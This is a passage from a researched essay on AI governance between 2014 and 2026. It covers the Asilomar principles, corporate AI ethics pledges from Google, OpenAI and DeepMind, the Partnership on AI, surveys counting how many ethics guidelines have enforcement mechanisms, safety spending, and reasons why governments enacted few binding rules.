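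- Recursive self-improvement (22): systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly need "strict safety and control measures".
- Common good (23): superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals and all of humanity, not one state or organisation.

Under principle 5, developers should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety, and under principle 10, highly autonomous systems should have goals that align with human values.

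A 90 per cent threshold favours wording that almost nobody can object to. Number 22 comes closest to restricting a laboratory, but it doesn't define "strict" and nobody is responsible for checking compliance. The threshold also measured agreement among the institute's guests, not among AI researchers generally. Even some signatories had doubts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with number 19 but disliked its hint that superhuman AI might come soon, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied that cryptographers always assume the worst case, and that people who prepared for very capable AI would lose nothing if they were wrong. But preparation takes money and attention, which was Weld's concern.

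The institute's page now shows 5,720 signatures, and California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018.

### What a signature cost

Critics usually objected that the signatories had bound themselves to nothing. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noted that signing a code without enforceable duties "costs developers nothing" but can bring them immediate benefits. Medicine also relies on broad principles, he wrote, but doctors have a profession whose aims match the public interest, long-established standards of good practice, and proven ways to turn principles into decisions, all of which AI developers lacked. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, thought the lack of enforcement was part of the attraction for companies, because guidelines could persuade legislators that no new laws were needed. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination,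 artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, was milder, calling such principles laudable but too abstract to give much guidance, and no substitute for law where human rights are at stake.

Defenders of principles accepted much of this. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues argued that agreeing on principles was important but "only a starting point". In *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, Seger thought principles were a weak starting point for detailed rules and were more valuable for their influence on the culture of AI research.

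Within about a year of the biologists' 1975 meeting, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep their federal grants. Nobody did the equivalent for the Asilomar AI principles, and most of the leading AI laboratories did not depend on public grants anyway.

The Future of Life Institute, which convened the conference, has since moved towards the critics' position. In February 2025 it called for "legally binding safety standards" like those in other high-impact industries (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In 2017 it had asked only that superintelligence serve everyone, but later in 2025 it launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement now has over 100,000 signatures.

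### DeepMind's unseen board

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics and safety board. In 2016 IEEE's committee on general AI cited the board as an example for others to follow, though Google had not disclosed its members.

In 2019, *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported that an agreement made at the time of the sale would give this board control of any general AI that DeepMind built. On paper, this was more power than any government had claimed, but only the parties to the agreement could enforce it, and outsiders could not tell whether the board was meeting. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure, and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would oversee DeepMind's ethics.

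Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. The framework lists dangerous capabilities to test for and is much more detailed than anything Google said about the board, but the company still judges its own results.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Charities, universities and public bodies soon joined. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) lists the BBC, UNICEF, the free-speech group Article 19 and the Chinese company Baidu among its members. Members accepted eight "tenets", including a commitment to make AI robust and reliable. The Partnership had no inspectors and could not fine anyone. It also depended on money from the companies whose conduct it hoped to improve.

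The Partnership on AI's working group on safety-critical AI started in 2018. In December 2019, the Partnership's researchers released SafeLife, a set of simple computer worlds for testing whether a program avoids side effects, one of the problems described in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A program earns points for tasks such as building a pattern out of living cells, and the researchers measure how much it damages other patterns. The Partnership later supported a public database of AI incidents and, in October 2023, published guidance on releasing large models safely.

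These products are useful, but any company could ignore them. Baidu and Access Now, a digital rights group, both left the Partnership in 2020. Access Now said it had not seen the Partnership change the attitudes of its corporate members. This is one dissatisfied member's judgement, but changing those attitudes was what the Partnership most needed to show it could do. The Partnership still exists, and ISO still lists it among the bodies that advise SC 42.

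### Google's four refusals

Google's AI principles of June 2018 came out of a revolt by its own staff. Thousands of employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several had resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published seven objectives, one of which was to build and test AI for safety. It also named four kinds of AI that it would not pursue:

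- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Google's promise about weapons was clearer than most principles because outsiders could recognise a breach, though they could not punish one. The employees had the leverage, because Google needed them and they were hard to replace.

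On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on applying its AI principles. More than 2,000 employees petitioned for the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The council could only have given advice, so dissolving it removed little outside control, but Google did not replace it with another outside body.

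The staff's influence did not last. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. On 4 February 2025 it removed all four refusals from its principles. Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, cited a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. In December 2025 the US Department of War chose Google's Gemini as the first model on its new AI platform for military staff.

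The case for letting democratic governments, not companies, decide how armies use AI is serious, but it would be stronger if those governments had written the rules. Tegmark made a similar point in February 2026, when the same department was pressing the AI company Anthropic to lift restrictions on military use of its models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, he said that safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to put such red lines into law.

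### OpenAI and the rival clause

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its founders wanted AI to benefit humanity and thought they could pursue this better without having to make a profit. In April 2018 the organisation published a charter, which states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and contains the most unusual promise any AI company made in the period. If another project came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Three conditions applied:

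1. The project had to be "value-aligned", meaning that it shared OpenAI's aims.
2. It had to be safety-conscious.
3. It had to be close to success. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The clause addressed a real danger that laboratories in a race would skip safety work. In it, OpenAI applied the Asilomar principle on race avoidance by committing to what it would do. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival met the conditions, and a company under commercial pressure can nearly always find a reason to doubt a competitor's values or caution. OpenAI has never announced that any rival qualified.

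OpenAI did act on another part of its charter, in which it said it expected to publish less because of safety concerns. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released larger versions in stages until it published the full one in November.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, with a cap on returns. Investors and employees had to accept that the charter came before their profits. This gave the charter some contractual weight by making it hard for an investor to sue OpenAI for putting safety first, though it gave nobody the right to sue if OpenAI failed to do so.

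The non-profit's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The episode showed that the board's legal power had little effect when the company's employees and investors opposed it, although the dispute was not about the rival clause.

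State law proved stronger because OpenAI's non-profit was a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge any plan that diverted it from its purpose. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI gave up a plan to free the business from the non-profit's control. A restructuring that October removed the cap on returns and left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A committee of the foundation can order the company to halt a model's release.

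## How wide a gap did surveys find between concern and rules?

Between 2014 and 2021, about a dozen surveys recorded what people had proposed, promised or enacted on AI. They found many statements of concern and few enforceable rules, though their estimates of how few varied. AlgorithmWatch, the campaign group that had criticised the European guidelines, found practical enforcement mechanisms in about 6 per cent of the ethics guidelines it collected. Two researchers at Arizona State University, who used a broader definition, found mechanisms in about 30 per cent of their texts. There was hardly any policy on general AI.

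No survey measured both concern and rules in the same group of people or documents, so any figure for the gap combines several partial counts. Most also did not count older laws that already applied to AI in cars, aircraft and medical devices.

### Policy on general AI

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy collected ideas for dealing with general AI before most governments took an interest. Their review, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), first appeared online in December 2014 and covers proposals of three kinds:

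- action by society, such as regulating research or giving it up altogether;
- external constraints on a system, such as confining it to a computer with no outside connections;
- internal design, which means building a system whose own goals make it safe.

The review sorts published arguments but does not count how many experts favoured each proposal, and nobody had tried most of the proposals on a real system. Still, it shows that suggestions were available to officials who wrote nothing about general AI in the following years.

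In May 2018, Everitt and colleagues looked for actual policy and argued in three steps that it could be said not to exist.

1. General AI is a distinct undertaking, with its own projects and its own risks, so governments could have had a separate policy for it.
2. In practice, what governments did about general AI was seldom separable from their policy on AI as a whole.
3. That wider policy consisted of money (grants, joint funding with industry and tax concessions) and preliminary work on ethical, legal and social questions, with detailed proposals to come later.

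In the European Union, for example, surveys found that public bodies and their industry partners had committed over €3 billion to research on AI and robotics. The EU had also held two rounds of consultation on liability, but neither the funding nor the consultations were specific to general AI.

The review is mostly about technical research. It covers policy in only about three pages and does not describe a systematic search. Some of the policy coverage was already out of date or soon became so. The review describes the European Commission's policy framework as forthcoming, although it had come out four weeks earlier. It also reports that the Trump administration had abandoned Obama's work on AI policy, but the administration later kept all seven strategies in Obama's research plan.

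Taken literally, their conclusion is also slightly too strong. The American plan had two sentences on long-term safety, and Japan's draft guidelines mentioned general AI in a footnote. But both passages were part of broader AI policies, which is what Everitt and colleagues meant by "seldom separable", and neither placed a duty on any developer.

### Forty-five projects, or seventy

In a 2016 survey of people who had presented work at two machine-learning conferences, nearly half wanted more safety research, while 11 per cent thought it already had too much priority, according to AI Impacts, a research group that helped run the survey. Only about a fifth of those invited replied, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so.

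*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects that were trying to build general AI. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, searched eight years of a specialist journal, seven years of conference proceedings, 11 earlier technical surveys and the web, according to the institute. He classified each project by seven attributes, including its country, size, goals and work on safety. Most projects were not active on safety, and academic projects were less likely to be active than corporate ones.

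The institute repeated the survey three years later. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 25 more projects that had been active in 2017, so the first survey had included fewer than two-thirds of the projects now known to have been active that year. They also reclassified the original 45 under slightly revised rules.

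| Work on the safety of general AI | Original 45 projects | 70 projects active in 2017 | 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active: has dedicated efforts | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate: acknowledges the problem only | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive: argues that the concern is misguided | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified: too little public information | 26 | 39 | 38 |

About a quarter of the projects were active on safety, whichever column one uses. Only a handful rejected the concern. The largest group had published nothing that the researchers could use to classify them, and some of those projects may have worked on safety without announcing it. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge this but still read the data as a sign of widespread neglect, which is reasonable because a project that took safety seriously would have had little reason to hide it.

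A bigger weakness is that the table gives every project equal weight, though they ranged from one person's hobby to organizations with more than 100 full-time staff. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the four projects in the top size class, were both active on safety, so probably well over a quarter of all developers worked for a safety-active project. But an "active" project could be doing very little safety work. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts DeepMind's technical safety group at three or four full-time researchers at the end of 2016, and OpenAI's at about one.

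There were too many teams working only on deep learning to examine one by one, so the survey also left out those that didn't say they were trying to build general AI. This excluded Google Brain, whose researchers had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and many other groups working on deep learning, which later produced the most general systems.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project and no sign in public records that any military was pursuing general AI for major strategic purposes. They concluded that governments would probably matter more as regulators than as developers. Between 2017 and 2020, the number of projects based at least partly in private companies rose from 32 to 39, while the number in universities fell from 21 to 15. Baum had suggested review boards for risky research, but these suit universities and by 2020 would have reached only about a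 fifth of the projects.

### Eighty-four documents

Surveys of ethics guidelines found far more documents. The best known, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) at ETH Zurich, found 84 containing ethical principles for AI. Of these, 27 came from web pages that already listed guidelines, 28 from following up to 200 Google results for each of six search phrases, 17 from the references in those documents, and 12 from monitoring new publications until 23 April 2019.

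One researcher labelled every relevant passage, using 3,457 labels in all. Two researchers then grouped the labels about ethics into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half:

| Principle | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

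Of the 84 documents, 88 per cent came out after 2016. Companies and government agencies issued nearly equal numbers, 19 and 18.

The category in the third row also includes security, precaution and harm of any kind, so the 71 per cent figure doesn't show how many documents dealt with AI safety. Where the documents specified a harm, it was usually discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. Jobin and colleagues also list rarer concerns, such as people losing skills or trust. They do not list loss of control over advanced AI, even though their sample includes the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's charter.

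The total of 84 also counts some organisations more than once. It includes two versions of IEEE's handbook, three annual reports from the AI Now Institute in New York and both White House documents of October 2016. The researchers read only English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Their list contains no document from a Chinese issuer, although China had published its national plan in 2017 and an English translation was available.

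Jobin and colleagues inferred a gap between principles and practice from disagreements within the documents about which principle should take priority, who should oversee compliance, and what a developer had to do. They did not count enforcement mechanisms. For example, some guidelines called for larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while others called for giving people more control over their data. A company trying to follow both would have no guidance on how to resolve the conflict.

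*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, covered a smaller set of 36 documents, including some from China, and grouped their contents under eight themes. Fairness appeared in all 36, safety and security in 81 per cent, and human control of technology in 69 per cent. The human control theme mostly concerned things like a person's right to have a human review a decision, which is very different from keeping control of a superintelligence. Because the team chose documents for their prominence, the percentages describe the most influential texts, not guidelines in general.

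The final version of Thilo Hagendorff's study compared 22 major guidelines. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80 per cent of them. He argued that guidelines favoured these subjects partly because engineers could treat them as technical problems. His explanation is plausible for privacy, where established methods exist, but his sample was small and he selected and read the documents himself.

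### Six per cent or thirty

AlgorithmWatch asked more directly whether anyone enforced the guidelines. It began an inventory in April 2019 and invited readers to send in examples. The inventory had 83 entries when AlgorithmWatch published its interim report, *Ethical AI guidelines* (2019). The staff classed 21 of these as voluntary commitments, quality seals or something similar, and only three of the 21 mentioned any oversight or quality control.

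A year later, *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) counted more than 160 guidelines and found practical enforcement mechanisms in ten. Companies mostly made voluntary commitments, while governments mostly issued recommendations to public bodies. Haas and Gießler thought even IEEE's handbook had little effect, because large companies such as Facebook and Google did not apply it, although many of their engineers belonged to IEEE.

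The first figure, three in 21, covers only commitments, while the second, ten in 160, covers every document, so the fall between them does not mean that enforcement became rarer. The inventory also depended on what readers sent in. In 2019 it listed 12 German entries and only six American ones, which reflects AlgorithmWatch's readership more than the two countries. A company that never publicly mentioned its review board would have counted as having no mechanism. Haas and Gießler do not explain what made a mechanism "practical", so another researcher could reach a somewhat different number.

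AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) kept growing slightly, and one of its pages gives a total of 173. AlgorithmWatch had no dedicated funding for the work and stopped accepting entries in April 2024, according to the archived site.

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University built a much larger database for *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It covers 634 programmes from 2001 to 2019, most of them from 2017 or later, and records about a hundred features of each. The programmes include standards, certification schemes and professional codes as well as principles. About 30 per cent of them had some publicly mentioned means of enforcement or implementation.

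| Survey | Texts covered | Texts with a mechanism | What counted as a mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch, 2019 | 21 voluntary commitments | 3 | Any mention of oversight or quality control |
| Haas and Gießler, 2020 | More than 160 guidelines | 10 | A "practical" enforcement mechanism |
| Gutierrez and Marchant, 2021 | 634 soft-law programmes | About 190 | Any public mention of enforcement or implementation |

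Most of the difference between 6 and 30 per cent probably comes from these definitions. In the Arizona database, an internal committee appointed to apply a company's principles counts as a mechanism, even if it reports to the executives whose products it reviews. Certification schemes include a mechanism almost by definition, and AlgorithmWatch collected few such schemes. The 6 per cent figure better indicates whether an outsider could make a company follow its principles, while the 30 per cent figure is more useful to someone designing a voluntary scheme because it shows that nearly 200 examples already existed.

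### Surveys of law and policy

In January 2019 the Law Library of Congress, which researches foreign law for American legislators, published *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Selected Jurisdictions*. Its legal specialists described each country's national strategy and its rules on subjects such as data protection, surveillance, driverless cars and autonomous weapons. They found that regulation was most advanced for driverless cars, especially for testing them on public roads. This fits the pattern of the period, in which legislators acted where there was a physical product and an existing regulator. The report describes laws country by country without scoring them, so readers cannot tell from it what share of AI uses the laws covered.

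Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues also worked country by country later that year, with specialists writing on Australia, China, Europe, India and the United States. They compared ethics initiatives with the relevant law, so they could see when a government promoted principles in a field where it had no statute. But five detailed cases are too few to estimate a worldwide percentage, and the study left out much of the world, including Africa and Latin America.

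Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues studied the role given to government in 49 policy documents from 2016 to 2018. The writers of these documents blamed some of AI's problems on the dominance of a few large companies, and wanted the state to promote the technology while also protecting people from its risks. They put great hope in public participation but were vague about how to stop powerful interests from capturing it. The study is good evidence of official thinking, but it does not examine whether the documents led to any action, and many led to very little.

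The surveys also start at different dates. Ulnicane and colleagues start in 2016, but Jobin and colleagues include a British research council's principles of robotics from 2011, and the Arizona database goes back to 2001. In all of them, the great majority of texts came after 2016.

### Rules that never mentioned AI

The Zurich sample included only documents that referred explicitly to AI or a closely related idea in their title or description. This is a sensible way to find ethics guidelines, but it excludes most of the binding law that applied to AI before 2020, because legislators had written that law to cover products and activities regardless of the technology involved.

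- Medical devices. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor interpreting them. The maker first had to submit a trial of 900 patients, in which the software correctly identified 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease. It could not legally have sold the product without the agency's permission.
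- Aviation. From August 2016 American rules kept small commercial drones below 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and away from people on the ground, unless the operator obtained a waiver. The rules applied equally to drones that steered themselves.
- Finance. In August 2012 faulty trading software lost the American firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million under a 2010 rule on risk controls. Since January 2018, firms in the EU that trade by algorithm have had to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, which amounts to a compulsory kill switch.
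- Machinery. A European directive of 2006 requires most machines to have an emergency stop, and this includes industrial robots.

These rules had penalties and inspectors, and some required evidence of safety before sale. Many of AI's most dangerous uses were therefore regulated in 2019, although the guideline surveys might suggest that AI was almost unregulated.

However, regulators with legal powers did not always use them. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The federal safety assessment for such cars was still voluntary, and in November 2019 American accident investigators recommended making it compulsory.

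Sector law also applies only when someone sells a product or carries out a regulated activity. No medical, aviation or financial regulator had authority over a laboratory that trained a general-purpose system and kept it on its own computers. Existing law therefore narrows the gap considerably for near-term safety but hardly at all for long-term safety.

### $1.1 billion against $3.3 million

Budgets are another measure of how much priority institutions gave their stated concerns. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015. In a 2016 interview, Obama guessed the figure was "probably less than a billion", according to Tech.co's *The U.S. Government Wants to Supercharge A.I. Research and Development*. He thought this was small compared with the space programme, which had once taken half a per cent of national income, or about $80 billion a year in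 today's economy.

The best estimate of world spending on long-term safety in those years comes from Sebastian Farquhar's guest post, which AI Impacts published in February 2017. He added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce the existential risk from superintelligence, counting only the relevant part if an organisation also did other work.

| Year | World spending on long-term safety | US federal AI research in 2015 as a multiple of it |
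|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | About 630 |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | About 335 |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | About 170 |

Only the middle row compares figures from the same year. It shows that in 2015 the US government spent about $335 on AI research for every dollar spent worldwide on long-term safety.

Both figures are uncertain. Farquhar's estimates for companies were very rough because he guessed how much time their researchers gave to safety and assumed that each full-time post cost $300,000. He also assumed that the Future of Life Institute's grants, announced in July 2015, funded no research until 2016. Most importantly, he left out mainstream work on verification, transparency and control, which might help with advanced systems but was hard to identify. Still, no plausible correction would bring the two amounts close together. The ratio would fall to about 110 if the true total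 for 2015 was three times his estimate, and rise to about 670 if it was half.

The federal figure has the opposite problem, since it includes an unknown amount of safety research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later searched the American military's research budget for the word "trust" and found it in only 11 of 287 components related to AI and 18 of 789 related to autonomy. This is a crude test, because a project on proving that a vehicle will not crash might never use the word.

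The government's later totals cannot extend the comparison either, because federal agencies used a new definition of AI research from the 2020 budget onwards. The *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing, states that its figures are comparable only with one another. Under the new definition, the request for non-military AI research in 2021 was $1.5 billion.

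Industry spent much more than the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) gives an estimate that American technology companies invested $20 billion to $30 billion in AI in 2016. That is roughly 3,000 to 4,600 times Farquhar's figure for the same year, though investment includes much besides research, such as putting products into use.

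Spending on long-term safety nearly quadrupled in two years. FHI and MIRI did almost all the work in 2014, but by 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit programme. Budgets for strategy and policy grew by only about 20 per cent in 2016, much more slowly than those for technical research, so the field was adding few people who could have helped governments draft rules.

### Did anyone follow the principles?

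People may follow a text that nobody can enforce, so counting enforcement mechanisms does not show whether people follow it. Andrew McNamara and colleagues tested whether a code of ethics affects decisions in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers short ethical dilemmas from software work, and told some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional body. The code made no observable difference to their answers. The experiment used imagined cases and a general code rather than one about AI, but it is among the few controlled tests of whether reading principles changes what engineers decide.

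Practical help was available to anyone who wanted it. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), an analysis of the gap between principles and their implementation, lists guidance on buying and auditing AI and worksheets such as the Ethics Canvas, though such a list can't show how many developers used these tools.

Governments had trouble carrying out even binding instructions. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho checked 45 requirements that two executive orders and a statute had placed on American federal agencies. One of the orders was President Trump's of February 2019. They found public evidence of compliance with fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements. Some agencies may have complied without publishing anything, but several of the requirements were to publish something.

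The most direct measurements of companies came in 2025. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The average score was just over half the available marks. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting a model's weights (the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it) was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could judge only what companies disclosed, which is a particular problem for security because a careful company might keep its precautions secret.

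Transparency was the principle that Jobin and colleagues found most often in 2019, but developers still score low on it. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects harder questions and newly included companies, so it does not prove that the same developers became more secretive.

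The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave none of the seven leading companies it graded more than a D for their plans to keep control of systems as capable as people. Outside experts awarded the grades, but the institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its choice of criteria is not neutral.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 counted 12 companies that had published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models in the previous year. These frameworks are more specific than the principles of 2019, and often list the dangerous capabilities that should trigger extra precautions. But the figure is another count of documents, and it doesn't show whether a company would delay a profitable model because its own framework required it.

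## Why did concern lead to so few binding rules?

Governments and companies wrote few rules even though they had heard the warnings and often repeated them. Six explanations are common. Experts told officials that general AI was decades away, officials feared regulating too early, and industry preferred principles to law. Countries were also competing, the people who worried about AI disagreed over which dangers to address first, and some safety advocates doubted that regulation would help. Experts' forecasts best explain why nobody regulated general AI, but they do little to explain the lack of rules for systems already in use.

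### General AI was "decades away"

Legislatures have limited time, and in 2016 the experts whom officials trusted thought general AI was at least decades away. The White House adopted their view, which Engadget reported in *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016).

Britain's National Risk Register could leave out a danger because it was too far in the future. The register covered emergencies with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, according to *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)* (weeatquince, 2022), a set of notes that a policy professional posted under a pseudonym on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each danger on the register was assigned to a minister, so one that experts expected in 2040 had no minister responsible for it.

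In a passage that MIRI quotes, the White House committee explained its forecast by saying that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI, and that decades of attempts to cross it by expanding narrow systems had made little headway. Later progress undermined this reasoning. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that they had tested mainly on translation. The most general systems of 2026 grew out of this narrow one as companies trained larger versions on more text. A single model can now translate, write software and solve very hard mathematics problems.

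Most recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The public and "superforecasters", who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In March 2025, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030. Many people accused him of believing company hype, but his estimates for the end of 2026 also proved too slow.

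Todd's review does not cover the 2016 forecasts, and the White House forecast is not strictly false yet, because its two decades end in 2036 and people still dispute whether current models count as general AI. But officials had treated a late date as the sober assumption, which left them with much less time than they expected. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had objected within weeks in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He suspected that officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did so to avoid alarming the public.

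The belief that advanced AI was far off was not a sufficient reason to do nothing. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that it could be, according to *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018). The White House committee thought that the right policies were almost the same whether or not the long-term fears were justified, so the date should have mattered little to it. The expectation of a long wait also cannot explain why there were so few rules for software that courts and employers were already using.

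### Too early, then too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Technology also develops faster than legislatures can pass and amend laws, which is known as the pacing problem and makes the dilemma worse.

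European law shows the difficulty of regulating both early and late. In 2017 the European Parliament acted early, but its definition of a smart robot would have excluded ChatGPT. The rules on general-purpose models came late. By the time the Commission could enforce them, in August 2026, companies had built these models into search engines, phones and office software.

Some legal scholars concluded that governments should rely on soft law. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, cite an argument that attempts to future-proof laws tend to fail and pre-emptive bans tend to harm a field in the long run.

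The dilemma is most serious for rules that describe a technology and much less serious for rules that describe a result. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, sets licence conditions and lets each site decide how to meet them. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety* proposed a similar regulator for the technology industry, staffed by technical experts and given "very high-level goals". Such a regulator would not need a new law each time engineers changed their methods.

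Waiting also makes sense only if somebody uses the time to prepare. Hiring technical staff, recording incidents and deciding who is responsible for a danger would have been cheap in 2016, and useful however the technology developed. The British MPs who thought it too soon to regulate wanted a commission to do this kind of work, but ministers turned it down.

### Principles as a substitute for law

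Ben Wagner, a technology policy scholar, made the best-known case against industry's preference for principles in a 2018 essay, "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation". He argued that ethics was becoming the easy option for companies and governments that did not want binding rules, and that companies could go "ethics shopping" for whichever values suited them. His tests for a serious ethical framework included independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law.

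Depending on the survey, only 6 to 30 per cent of the texts on AI written before 2020 had any means of enforcement. Thomas Metzinger complained that industry representatives had helped to remove the red lines from the European guidelines. Perry and Uuk also report a claim that some AI companies and academics dismissed superintelligence out of self-interest. They compare the possible effect with the tobacco industry's influence on research into smoking and cancer.

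Tobacco companies were disputing measured deaths, whereas AI companies were disputing a forecast, so the comparison needs care. Self-interest is also hard to prove. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted Bostrom's account of superintelligence but still asked for new statutes on liability. In the Zurich survey, government agencies had issued almost as many sets of principles as companies had. Companies may have lobbied for this outcome, but many officials also seem to have preferred principles to binding rules.

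Defenders of soft law reply that it often comes before a statute. The seven requirements in the 2019 European guidelines reappeared in the AI Act. California's 2025 law makes the largest developers publish safety plans, as several had already been doing voluntarily. In both cases, legislators could borrow wording and see what companies were able to do.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks principles are always worthless, but a weaker one to Wagner, because a company that wants to avoid regulation gains from every year of delay. Voluntary principles also don't reliably become law. Google dropped its pledge on weapons, which had never become law, and Singapore's framework is still voluntary.

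### "The leader in the world"

A government that restricts its own companies may fear falling behind countries that do not. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the leader in the world", which Everitt and colleagues cite as typical of growing rhetoric about an AI arms race. They also report that South Korea and Japan quickly began large investment programmes in response to AlphaGo's victory and China's activities.

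Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, examined this rhetoric in a 2018 paper, "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage". They described three dangers:

- Talk of a race can make countries less willing to discuss safety together, even if nobody is really racing.
- A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict.
- A country or company that won might hold far too much power.

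In a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, cited by Everitt and colleagues, sharing information between rival teams makes a dangerous race more likely. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to skip precautions. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that monitoring would need to be combined with limits on what teams could do.

The timing suggests that competition was not the original cause. The White House and the House of Commons committee both advised against general AI regulation in October 2016, nine months before China published its plan and almost a year before Putin's remark. The British trade body techUK was already warning that rules could make the country lose its lead, but most of the rhetoric about an arms race came later and probably reinforced a decision that governments had already made.

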